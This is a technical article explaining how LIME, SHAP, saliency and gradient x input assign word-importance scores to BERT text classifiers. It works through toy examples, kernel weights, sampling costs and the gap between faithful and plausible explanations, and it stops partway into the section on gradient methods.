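# LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, saliency and attention as explanations of BERT text classifiers

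## What a word-importance score for a BERT classifier is

BERT is a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018. After further training on labelled examples, it can classify texts such as film reviews, e-mails or social media posts by assigning each one a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative". A word-importance score is a number that expresses how much one word in a text mattered to the label the classifier assigned. Six common methods of computing these scores are LIME, SHAP, saliency, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and attention weights. They often give different scores for the same classifier and sentence, largely because each method defines "mattered" differently.

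### The BERT family and its uses

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two steps. In pre-training, it learned to fill in hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles. In fine-tuning, they added one output layer and adjusted all the weights on labelled examples of a particular task. BERT is an encoder, meaning it processes the whole text at once and represents each word using the words on both sides. The models behind chatbots are mostly decoders, which process and generate text from left to right.

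Several later encoders belong to the same family. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was trained differently. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT, and DeBERTa handles word order inside its attention layers. ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues presented in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT.

These models are still widely used. Warner and colleagues list their uses as document search, classification, finding names in text, catching toxic prompts before a chatbot answers them, and routing queries in systems of AI agents. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, but according to a 2025 community article on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads from the 50 most downloaded publishers, against 9.5% for decoders.

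Cost is much of the reason people still use BERT classifiers. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with two prompted chatbot models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer chatbot models have since overtaken. On news topics, the best encoder scored 94.6 out of 100 and the best chatbot model 91.4. On film reviews, the chatbot models led by 96.5 to 94.8. Classifying a million film reviews cost about $25 with BERT and between $843 and $2,120 with the chatbot models. In *Language Models for Text Classification* (September 2026), Raschka still expected a special-purpose classifier to compete with Jev, a new general-purpose decision model built for speed, on a narrow, well-defined task. Researchers also still train new encoders, such as *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), an English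 model with eight layers and 31 million parameters, less than a third of the size of the standard BERT.

### From a sentence to a label

Before BERT classifies a review such as "The film was not good", software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units that BERT processes. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces, so "embeddings" becomes "em", "##bed", "##ding" and "##s". It also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. Each importance score is for a token, so a program that displays scores for whole words has to combine the scores of a word's pieces, usually by adding them.

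BERT then turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base-size model, by adding three learned vectors called embeddings. The word embedding depends on which token it is, and the position embedding depends on where the token is in the text. The segment embedding marks whether the token belongs to the first or second part of a paired input, such as a question with its answer. All tokens in a single review have the same segment embedding. ModernBERT encodes position in the attention step instead of adding a position embedding.

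The sum goes through layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, an operation that Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced in *Layer Normalization* (2016) to make training faster and more stable. For a vector x with H coordinates it computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_j,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}x_k,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}(x_k-\mu)^2 .$$

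Here μ is the mean of the coordinates and σ² is their variance. The network learns γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before γ and β are applied, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.22, 0, 1.22). As Ba and colleagues point out, multiplying a whole input by a constant leaves the result unchanged. So if a procedure makes a token's summed embedding ten times longer, the layers above receive almost exactly the same input as before.

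The vectors then pass through twelve layers, in each of which attention combines information from different tokens. For every token, the layer computes a set of weights, one for each token in the text, that add up to 1. It then averages all the tokens' vectors with those weights, after a learned transformation. Each layer does this in twelve parallel "attention heads", each with its own weights. The layer adds the result to the token's existing vector, normalises again, and passes each token's vector separately through the layer's own small network. After one layer, the vector at the position of "good" can already contain some information about "not".

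At the top, the classifier uses only the final vector at the [CLS] position. It multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights with one row for each class, and the result is one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where z_c is the logit for class c. With a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 0.88.

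### What the scores measure

An attribution method gives every token of an input a number for its importance to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a function φ(f, x) of a model f and an input x that returns one number per input feature. For a model with several classes, they let f be the logit of one chosen class. Using the logit rather than the probability matters because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. With two classes and the other logit fixed at 0, raising the chosen logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 lifts the probability only from 0.98 to just under 1.00. A word responsible for the second rise would look negligible on the probability scale.

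The scores also apply only to the text they were computed for. "Good" may strongly affect the prediction for one review and have no effect on the next, so a high score in one review doesn't show how the classifier treats the word in general.

A word-importance score can be signed, showing both the size of a token's effect and whether it pushes towards or away from the class, or absolute, showing only the size. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) tested LSTMs, an older type of network, by erasing words from film reviews one at a time and measuring the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Erasing "greatest" or "hated" usually hurt the prediction, so these words got high positive scores. Other words got negative scores because the network did better without them. One was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance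 by michelle williams", which human raters had marked as negative. Another was "bonehead" in strong praise for "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". An absolute score would put "revelatory" among the important words of its review without showing that it pulled the network towards the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues scored words against the correct label, so the sign of a score means something different than it does when words are scored against the class the model predicted. On a misclassified review, the two signs can be opposite. From here on, a score refers to the logit of a stated class.

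Several methods rely on the gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding is a vector of 768 slopes, one for each coordinate. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes when that coordinate changes by a very small amount and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation computes the slopes for all tokens in a single backward pass. The gradient is defined only for embeddings, because tokens are discrete and can't change by small amounts. A gradient-based method must also reduce the 768 slopes to one number per token, and there is more than one way to do this.

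### A two-word example

A function small enough to work out by hand makes the methods easier to compare. Let the text be "not good". Let g be 1 when "good" is present and 0 when it is absent, and let n do the same for "not". The logit for the positive class is

$$F(g,n)=2g-0.5n-3gn .$$

F is a toy model, whereas a real BERT has 110 million parameters and no such simple formula. But F captures one thing that real classifiers must handle, which is that "not" reverses the effect of "good". The last term produces this reversal, since it is zero unless both words are present. If the negative class keeps a logit of 0, the results for the four possible texts are as follows.

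| Text | g | n | F | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| not | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, which scores a token by the change in output when that token alone is removed or masked. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define the importance of an input token in this way: the logit for the full text, minus the logit after a stand-in for absence has taken the token's place. For "not good" the calculation is

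- "good": F(1,1) − F(0,1) = −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1
- "not": F(1,1) − F(1,0) = −1.5 − 2 = −3.5

Both words push the prediction away from the positive class, "not" much more strongly than "good". The negative score for "good" is right for this text because adding "good" to "not" lowers F from −0.5 to −1.5, even though "good" by itself raises F by 2. The two scores add up to −4.5, but F changes by only −1.5 from the empty text to the full one. Removing either word removes the whole interaction term of −3, so leave-one-out counts it twice.

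With a real BERT, the method needs one run of the model on the full text and one more for each token. Unlike the toy, BERT has no input value that marks a word as absent, so one has to choose how to remove it. One can delete the token, which shifts every later token one position earlier, or replace it with the special token [MASK]. In pre-training, [MASK] replaces most of the words BERT has to guess, but Devlin and colleagues note that it never occurs in fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned classifier has not been trained to label texts that contain it.

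### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often confuse two different goals for an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The leave-one-out score of −1 for "good" is accurate about F but would puzzle many readers. They would find a score of +2 more plausible, but it would misreport what the word does in "not good".

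Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here, because the judge would trust it without good reason. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Helping users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. They argue that human approval isn't evidence either, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and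 would not need the explanation.

In measurements too, the most plausible scores are not always the most faithful. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight attribution methods on film reviews with a classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. It measured plausibility by comparing the scores with phrases that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label, and faithfulness by perturbing or removing high-scoring tokens and recording the effect on the model's predictions or performance. SHAP ranked first on all three plausibility measures but on none of the four faithfulness measures.

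Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the task and even with the input. They also note that every display of scores over words relies on the assumption that the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, though they do not endorse it. The assumption fails in F, where "good" adds 2 on its own but subtracts 1 after "not", so no single number can represent both effects.

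### Four views of importance

The methods define importance differently. For LIME and SHAP, a word matters if removing it changes the output. Saliency and gradient × input measure sensitivity, so a word matters if the output responds strongly to small changes in its embedding. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the actual text with a reference input, some kind of "empty" text, and a word matters to the extent that it accounts for the change in output between the two. For attention-based explanations, a word matters if the model's attention layers give it large weights.

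## Removing words and watching the output: LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP score words by hiding some of them, running the classifier on the rest and recording how its output changes. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, call them the two most widely adopted methods for explaining a trained model's predictions. Unlike leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP hide many words at once, in many combinations, and reduce the results to one number per word.

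### The case for removing words

Removing words to explain a prediction requires only the model's outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to treat every classifier as a black box, so it works equally well on BERT, a decision tree or a commercial classifier whose weights are secret. Removing words also shows what the classifier would have done without a given word, which users can understand without a technical background. A user who doubts the explanation can delete the word and run the classifier again. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to an embedding, which a writer cannot make by editing the text.

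Hiding several words at once also helps when words are redundant. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a review contains "superb" or "excellent" and 0 otherwise. In a review that contains both, removing either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, even though they alone determine the output. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this problem when they tested LIME on small decision trees and logistic regressions for book and DVD reviews. Each model used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of them. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because changing a single word often didn't affect the prediction.

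LIME has also revealed a fault that wasn't apparent from a classifier's test accuracy. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages from outside the dataset, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. After people removed many such words by hand, a retrained version reached 69.0% on those pages, although it scored lower than the first on the original test data. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two versions were good at picking the better one. This is evidence that the explanations are useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that useful explanations aren't necessarily faithful. The evidence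 for faithfulness comes from the test with known words, which covered only simple models.

### LIME step by step

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain one prediction, it fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier around one input. For text the surrogate is linear, with one coefficient per word plus a constant. The standard Python package goes through these steps:

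1. Split the text into its d distinct words.
2. Make several thousand altered copies. For each copy, draw a number s between 1 and d at random, pick s words at random and delete them. Record the copy as a mask z, a list with a 1 for every word that is still there and a 0 for every missing one.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and note its output for the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original text.
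5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the outputs from the masks, keep a handful of words and report their coefficients as the scores.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad g(z)=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_j ,$$

where f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy with mask z, π(z) is the copy's weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than K words, so that the explanation stays short. Searching for the best K words exactly would take too long. They therefore choose the words with Lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the K coefficients by ordinary least squares. The current LIME package differs a little. It adds words one by one if the user wants six or fewer, and otherwise keeps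 the words with the largest coefficients in a fit to all of them.

The weight comes from an exponential kernel,

$$\pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad D(z)=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{s}{d}} .$$

D is the cosine distance between the copy's mask and a mask made up entirely of ones, and ν is the kernel width. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out, the weight depends only on how many words are missing. A copy without "not" counts exactly as much as a copy without "the". The formula gives the following weights:

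| Share of words removed | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.25 (default) | ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

(The LIME package multiplies distances by 100, so its default width appears there as 25.) At the default, a copy with half its words removed gets half the weight of the full text, so the neighborhood LIME treats as "local" is broad.

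The toy function F(g, n) = 2g − 0.5n − 3gn shows how the kernel width affects the scores. Keeping or removing each word of "not good" gives four possible texts. If all four count equally, the regression gives "good" a coefficient of +0.5 and "not" a coefficient of −2, with a constant of 0.75. As the weight on the empty text shrinks to zero, the regression has only three texts to fit with three numbers, so it can fit them exactly. The coefficients become −1 and −3.5, which are the leave-one-out scores. Running each of the four texts once and applying LIME's kernel at its default width gives the empty text a weight of 0.0003 and coefficients within 0.01 of −1 and −3.5. The coefficient of "good" reaches zero when the kernel is widened to about 0.66 and is positive at larger widths.

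Both signs are defensible, because the positive one averages over texts with and without "not", while the negative one applies to this text. But a user who sees only one of the two numbers cannot tell that the other exists. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same reversal in an experiment where the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. ELI5, another Python package, by default uses the cosine similarity itself as the weight, without a width.

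### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For a text classifier, one starts with every token hidden, reveals the tokens one at a time in some order, and notes how much the logit changes when token i appears. The average of that change over all possible orders is the token's Shapley value:

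$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

N is the set of all M tokens, and v(S) is the logit when only the tokens in S are visible. The fraction is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before token i.

Two words can be added in two orders. "Good" raises F from 0 to 2 when it comes first and lowers F from −0.5 to −1.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of +2 and −1, or +0.5. "Not" changes F by −0.5 when it comes first and by −3.5 when it comes second, so its value is −2. The two values add up to −1.5, which is the difference between F for "not good" and F for the empty text, whereas the leave-one-out scores added up to −4.5.

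Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley values with three properties. Local accuracy, also called completeness, means that the scores and the output for the fully hidden text add up to the output for the actual text. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a token contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other tokens are visible, its score in the first model is at least as high. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with all three properties. LIME's scores generally lack at least one of them because Ribeiro and colleagues chose its kernel and penalty by rule of thumb.

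LIME with equal weights gave the same two numbers on F as SHAP, but only because the text has two words. If a logit is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, a regression with equal weights on the eight possible texts gives each word 0.25, which leaves a quarter of the output unexplained, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each.

The proof of uniqueness takes v as given, but v depends on how tokens are hidden. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to hide a token: replacing it with a fixed substitute, drawing a replacement from background data without regard to the rest of the text, or drawing one that is likely given the visible tokens. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the third way but approximate it with simpler substitutes. The second and third ways give the same values only if the features are independent, which the words of a sentence are not. Two people can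 therefore correctly compute different Shapley values for the same review if one deletes tokens and the other replaces them with [MASK]. A classifier may also react to the gaps or masks themselves, which is a problem for every method that hides tokens.

KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP closest to LIME. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's own regression produces Shapley values if one drops the penalty and replaces the kernel with

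$$\pi(z)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)},$$

where k is the number of visible tokens. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to be exactly right for the fully hidden text and for the full text. In the case of F, the two scores must therefore add up to −1.5. The only other texts are "good", where F is 2, and "not", where it is −0.5, and both have the same weight. Least squares lowers both numbers by 1.5 to meet the constraint, and the result is again +0.5 and −2. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, present KernelSHAP as one case of a general recipe, in which one picks a simple kind of model, a way of perturbing the input and a measure of error, and then fits the simple model to the complicated one.

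LIME's kernel gives the most weight to nearly complete texts, while the Shapley kernel gives as much weight to nearly empty texts as to nearly complete ones, and little to those in between. With 20 tokens, a text with one or 19 visible tokens has a Shapley weight of 0.05, and a text with ten has a weight of about one millionth. KernelSHAP's explanation of a review thus depends heavily on how the classifier treats almost blank versions of it, even though these differ greatly from the original.

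### How many model calls each method needs

An exact Shapley calculation needs the model's output for every subset of tokens, so a text with M tokens takes 2^M calls to the model. This is about a million calls for 20 tokens and 4.3 billion for 32, so in practice all SHAP software for BERT approximates Shapley values.

One approach is to sample orders instead of trying them all. Revealing M tokens one by one takes M + 1 calls to the model and gives one contribution per token. Each token's score is its average contribution over the sampled orders. KernelSHAP instead samples subsets and runs the regression. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, the regression was much more accurate than sampling orders on two decision trees, one with ten features and one that used three of 100 features. Sampling orders is still common.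 According to Tessl's listing of the SHAP package's functions, the permutation explainer stops after 500 evaluations by default, which is enough for about ten orders when the text has 50 tokens.

Partition SHAP reduces the number of model calls by grouping tokens in a tree. At the top, it divides the text into two halves, A and B, and runs the model on each half alone. The credit for A is the average of what A adds to the output when B is hidden and when B is visible. The method then divides A in the same way, once with B hidden and once with B visible, and continues down to single tokens. Game theorists call the results Owen values. According to SHAP's documentation, the number of calls grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced. The scheme described here takes 684 calls for 32 tokens.

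| Procedure | Model calls for a text of 32 tokens |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 33 |
| SHAP, one random order | 33 |
| SHAP permutation sampling, default limit | 500 |
| Partition SHAP, complete tree | 684 |
| LIME package, default | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 4,294,967,296 |

If Partition SHAP reaches its limit on calls before it gets to the bottom of the tree, some credit stays with groups of tokens. SHAP's *Partition explainer* page presents this as reasonable for text, where a group is a run of neighbouring words. The tree also affects the scores. If it joins the second and third words in the earlier example, where the logit is 1 only when all three words are present, the first word gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each, instead of 1/3 each. Partition SHAP and ordinary Shapley values are guaranteed to agree only for models without interactions. This matters for BERT because "SHAP"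 often means Partition SHAP there. For example, ferret, a toolkit for explaining text classifiers, runs Partition SHAP under that name by default.

LIME and SHAP are much slower than gradient methods. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.9 seconds per text for LIME and 11.6 seconds for SHAP, with 5,000 samples each, against 0.01 seconds for a single gradient. Two faster variants of SHAP, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, adapt methods from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

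### What LIME recovers on simple text models

LIME's scores should at least be right for a classifier so simple that the right answer is obvious. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what LIME's default procedure for text converges to as the number of copies grows. When the kernel is wide, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the classifier's average output over copies that contain the word, minus the same average for a typical word of the text.

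For a model that outputs 1 if a given word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also analyze a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a wide kernel, their formulas give "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, each of the other two words about 0.2, and words the tree ignores close to 0. "Food" should have the highest coefficient because it is sufficient alone. They also proved that LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of the two explanations, which extends these results to larger models built by adding such models together.

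They also looked at linear models that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare elsewhere. LIME's score for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. This factor is the same for all words, so LIME ranks them correctly.

These guarantees don't apply to BERT, though few explanation methods for text have any. In the tree and the linear model, a word's role is the same wherever it appears, whereas BERT's response to "good" depends on the word's position and neighbours.

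### Differences between runs

LIME draws its copies at random, so running it twice on the same review gives different scores. Zia and Malik mention this instability as a known weakness. Using more copies reduces it slowly. In Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem, halving the error takes four times as many copies. The number of copies that the theorem guarantees to be enough is impractically large. It grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²), a factor of about 10^69 at the default kernel width ν. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that their guarantee becomes poor for long texts and narrow kernels.

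LIME does better in practice than the theorem guarantees. They ran it 100 times with 5,000 copies on a restaurant review of 35 distinct words, and the scores agreed well with their predictions. However, the model was the small tree, and a BERT classifier's output varies in more complicated ways as words are removed. Default settings also differ widely between packages. Interpreto, a newer library, makes only 100 altered copies by default. For a review of 60 words, that leaves 100 data points to estimate 61 numbers, so the scores are likely to be noisy.

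Fixing the random seed makes LIME return the same scores each time, but doesn't make them more accurate. It is better to run LIME with several seeds and check whether the top words stay the same. SHAP's sampling methods need the same check, but Partition SHAP doesn't depend on random draws when it completes the tree.

### Whole words, word pieces and the output scale

The LIME package splits text into ordinary words rather than BERT's tokens. By default it removes every occurrence of a word at once, so two uses of "good" in a review share one score. LIME's documentation says to turn this off only if the classifier uses word order, which BERT does. LIME then scores each position separately and replaces a hidden word with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. BERT was not trained to treat that string as a sign of a missing word, so it makes more sense to use the setting that lets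 LIME insert [MASK]. The ELI5 documentation notes that a surrogate that distinguishes positions can become noisier and need more samples.

SHAP hides the units its tokenizer produces, which are word pieces with BERT's tokenizer. Hiding "##bed" in "embeddings" leaves "em", "##ding" and "##s", a sequence that doesn't occur in normal text. The scores of a word's pieces also don't generally add up to the score the word would get as a single unit. Suppose the logit is 1 when three tokens are all present and 0 otherwise, and two of those tokens are pieces of one word. The Shapley values of the two pieces add up to 2/3, but the word's value is 1/2 if it is hidden as a unit. Partition SHAP avoids this discrepancy if its tree joins the pieces of each word first, because a group always gets the credit it would get as a single unit.

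The same method can hide different units of text in different implementations. The version of LIME in ferret hides BERT's tokens, while Interpreto's hides whole words by default and can also hide tokens or sentences.

Packages also differ in which output they explain. The LIME package expects probabilities, and ferret's SHAP also uses them. Interpreto uses logits, and SHAP's official example *Using custom functions and tokenizers* first converts a sentiment classifier's probabilities to log-odds. For "not good", the Shapley values in terms of probability are +0.09 and −0.41, which sum to the drop from 0.50 to 0.18. A study that compares LIME on probabilities with another method on logits is partly comparing the two scales.

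### What a linear surrogate loses when words interact

LIME and SHAP both describe a classifier with a sum of separate word scores, but F is not such a sum, so no two scores and a constant can match all four outputs. The methods differ in where the error falls. If the four texts are weighted equally, LIME's surrogate is wrong by 0.75 on each of them. The Shapley values are exact for the full text and the empty one, but wrong by 1.5 on each of the other two. According to them, removing "not" would raise F from −1.5 to 0.5, but it actually raises F to 2. The leave-one-out scores are correct for removing either word alone but wrong by 3 for removing both.

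Leemann and colleagues argue that this problem is built into transformers, the attention-based networks that include BERT. An additive model sums word scores, so repeating a positive word should raise its output every time. But an attention layer averages the tokens' vectors, so a text that repeats one token ten times gives the same result as a single copy. They prove that no transformer without position embeddings can behave like an additive model on all texts, apart from trivial cases. With position embeddings it would be possible in principle, but they argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn the required calculation.

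The test used artificial texts made from ten words, each with a fixed weight, and labels based on the sum of the weights. After training, the transformers gave almost the same output no matter how often the word "perfect" appeared, while ordinary fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. SHAP should have given each "perfect" a score of 1.5, but on BERT the scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

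In that last result, SHAP's scores were faithful to the model. If BERT's output barely changes with the number of repetitions, SHAP is right to divide a fixed total among more and more copies. The scores didn't reveal the rule behind the data because BERT hadn't learned it. This is a serious problem for scientists who use explanations to learn about their data, but less so for someone who wants to know what the classifier does.

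The proof is also narrower than the title suggests, because it depends on texts having different lengths. Replacing words with [MASK] keeps the length fixed, and an average over a fixed number of tokens is a sum divided by a constant, which a transformer can represent. LIME also needs the classifier to be only roughly additive, and only around one review. One would have to measure whether BERT is close enough to additive there.

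Leemann and colleagues measured it by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each method's scores to predict the change in output. LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods with one score per token all performed about equally, which may mean that they had reached the limit of what such scores can do. A surrogate of their own, SLALOM, had up to 70% less error than the next best method. It gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s, and predicts

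$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

So one score per token loses information about real classifiers, and much of it is recoverable. However, SLALOM can represent one word outweighing another, but not one word reversing another's meaning, because its prediction is a weighted average. If "good" alone gives 2 and "not" alone gives −0.5, its prediction for "not good" must lie between those two numbers, while F for "not good" is −1.5.

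Defenders of LIME and SHAP have several replies. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded from the start that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They proposed measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user. The LIME package returns R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate accounts for. For F with equal weights, R² is 0.65, so the user can see that the surrogate misses part of F's behaviour. But R² measures the fit only in the region that the kernel covers. With a narrow kernel, the surrogate fits F almost perfectly in that region, yet it predicts a logit of 3 for the empty text, where F is 0.

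Another reply is that most users want to know which words matter most, and a method can rank words correctly even when the sizes of its scores are wrong. Leemann and colleagues' own results support this. They inserted tokens into film reviews in order of importance and measured how quickly BERT arrived at its prediction. LIME and SHAP both scored 0.026 or better, where lower is better, and the best version of SLALOM scored 0.023. Errors in size may therefore matter little for a display that highlights the five most important words, but they do matter to someone who wants to know what would happen if a particular phrase were removed.

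Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label other inputs, beyond what the prediction alone reveals. Even exact SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, though they pass for trees of limited depth. The theorems are about tabular data, so they prove nothing about BERT, but they suggest that a user should be slow to generalise from the scores of one review. Günther and colleagues accept that this may not be a big problem when people use explanations to explore data or find bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues' discovery of "Posting" was such a case, because the scores led to a suspicion that a count of the training data then confirmed.

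Explanations can also give scores to groups of words, not only to single words. The phrase "not good" as a whole changes F by −1.5, and that figure is unambiguous. Partition SHAP already computes scores for groups as it moves down its tree, and SHAP's text display can retain interactions between groups of tokens. *PE* (2024) builds the groups from the text itself. It places word embeddings in a curved space suited to hierarchies, estimates Shapley-style contributions for clusters of words, and joins similar clusters step by step into a tree. For 32 tokens, a tree that joins two groups at a time has 31 groups in addition to the tokens themselves, so the reader has about twice as many numbers to read.

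## Measuring sensitivity: saliency and gradient × input

Saliency and gradient × input score words without changing the text. Both start from the gradient of the logit with respect to each token's embedding. Saliency is the size of this gradient, while gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the embedding.

### The case for gradients

Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that computing gradients takes one extra line of code, one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas LIME typically needs thousands of runs of the model. Gradient computation also involves no random sampling, so repeated runs agree apart from rounding. The user doesn't have to choose a kernel width, a number of samples or a reference input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language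 Models* that people explaining a real prediction usually have no known right answer to tune such settings against.

The gradient is also computed on the actual text, so the classifier has no gaps or masks to react to, and it depends on every layer between the embeddings and the logit. Some related methods replace the gradient with a modified backward pass and lose this dependence on every layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many of these methods, unlike plain gradients, produced almost the same explanations for image classifiers after the last layers' weights were randomised.

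### From images to film reviews

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced saliency maps to show which pixels of a photograph supported a class. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{\top}I+b,\qquad w=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\Big|_{I_0}.$$

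The weights w are the gradient of the class score, so "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" uses their absolute values as importance scores. A pixel's score is the largest of its three absolute gradients, one per colour channel. The paper also gives a second interpretation, that the pixels with the highest importance scores are those where a small change affects the class score most.

Words don't vary continuously as pixels do. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, dealt with this by treating a word's presence as a number t that equals 1 in the actual text. The network then receives t times the word's embedding x, and the slope of its output z with respect to t is

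$$\frac{d}{dt}\,z(t\,x)\Big|_{t=1}=\nabla_x z\cdot x .$$

Gradient × input measures how fast the output changes as a token's embedding is scaled up or down. If the output changed linearly with this scaling, the score would equal the drop in the output from shrinking the embedding to zero.

Denil and colleagues used the absolute values of such scores, computed on the training loss, to pick sentences from film reviews. A separate, simple classifier labelled 82.8% of reviews correctly from the top-scoring fifth of their sentences, compared with 83.0% from full reviews and 73.2% from a random fifth. The selected sentences conveyed the reviews' sentiment, but the test doesn't show that the original network relied on them.

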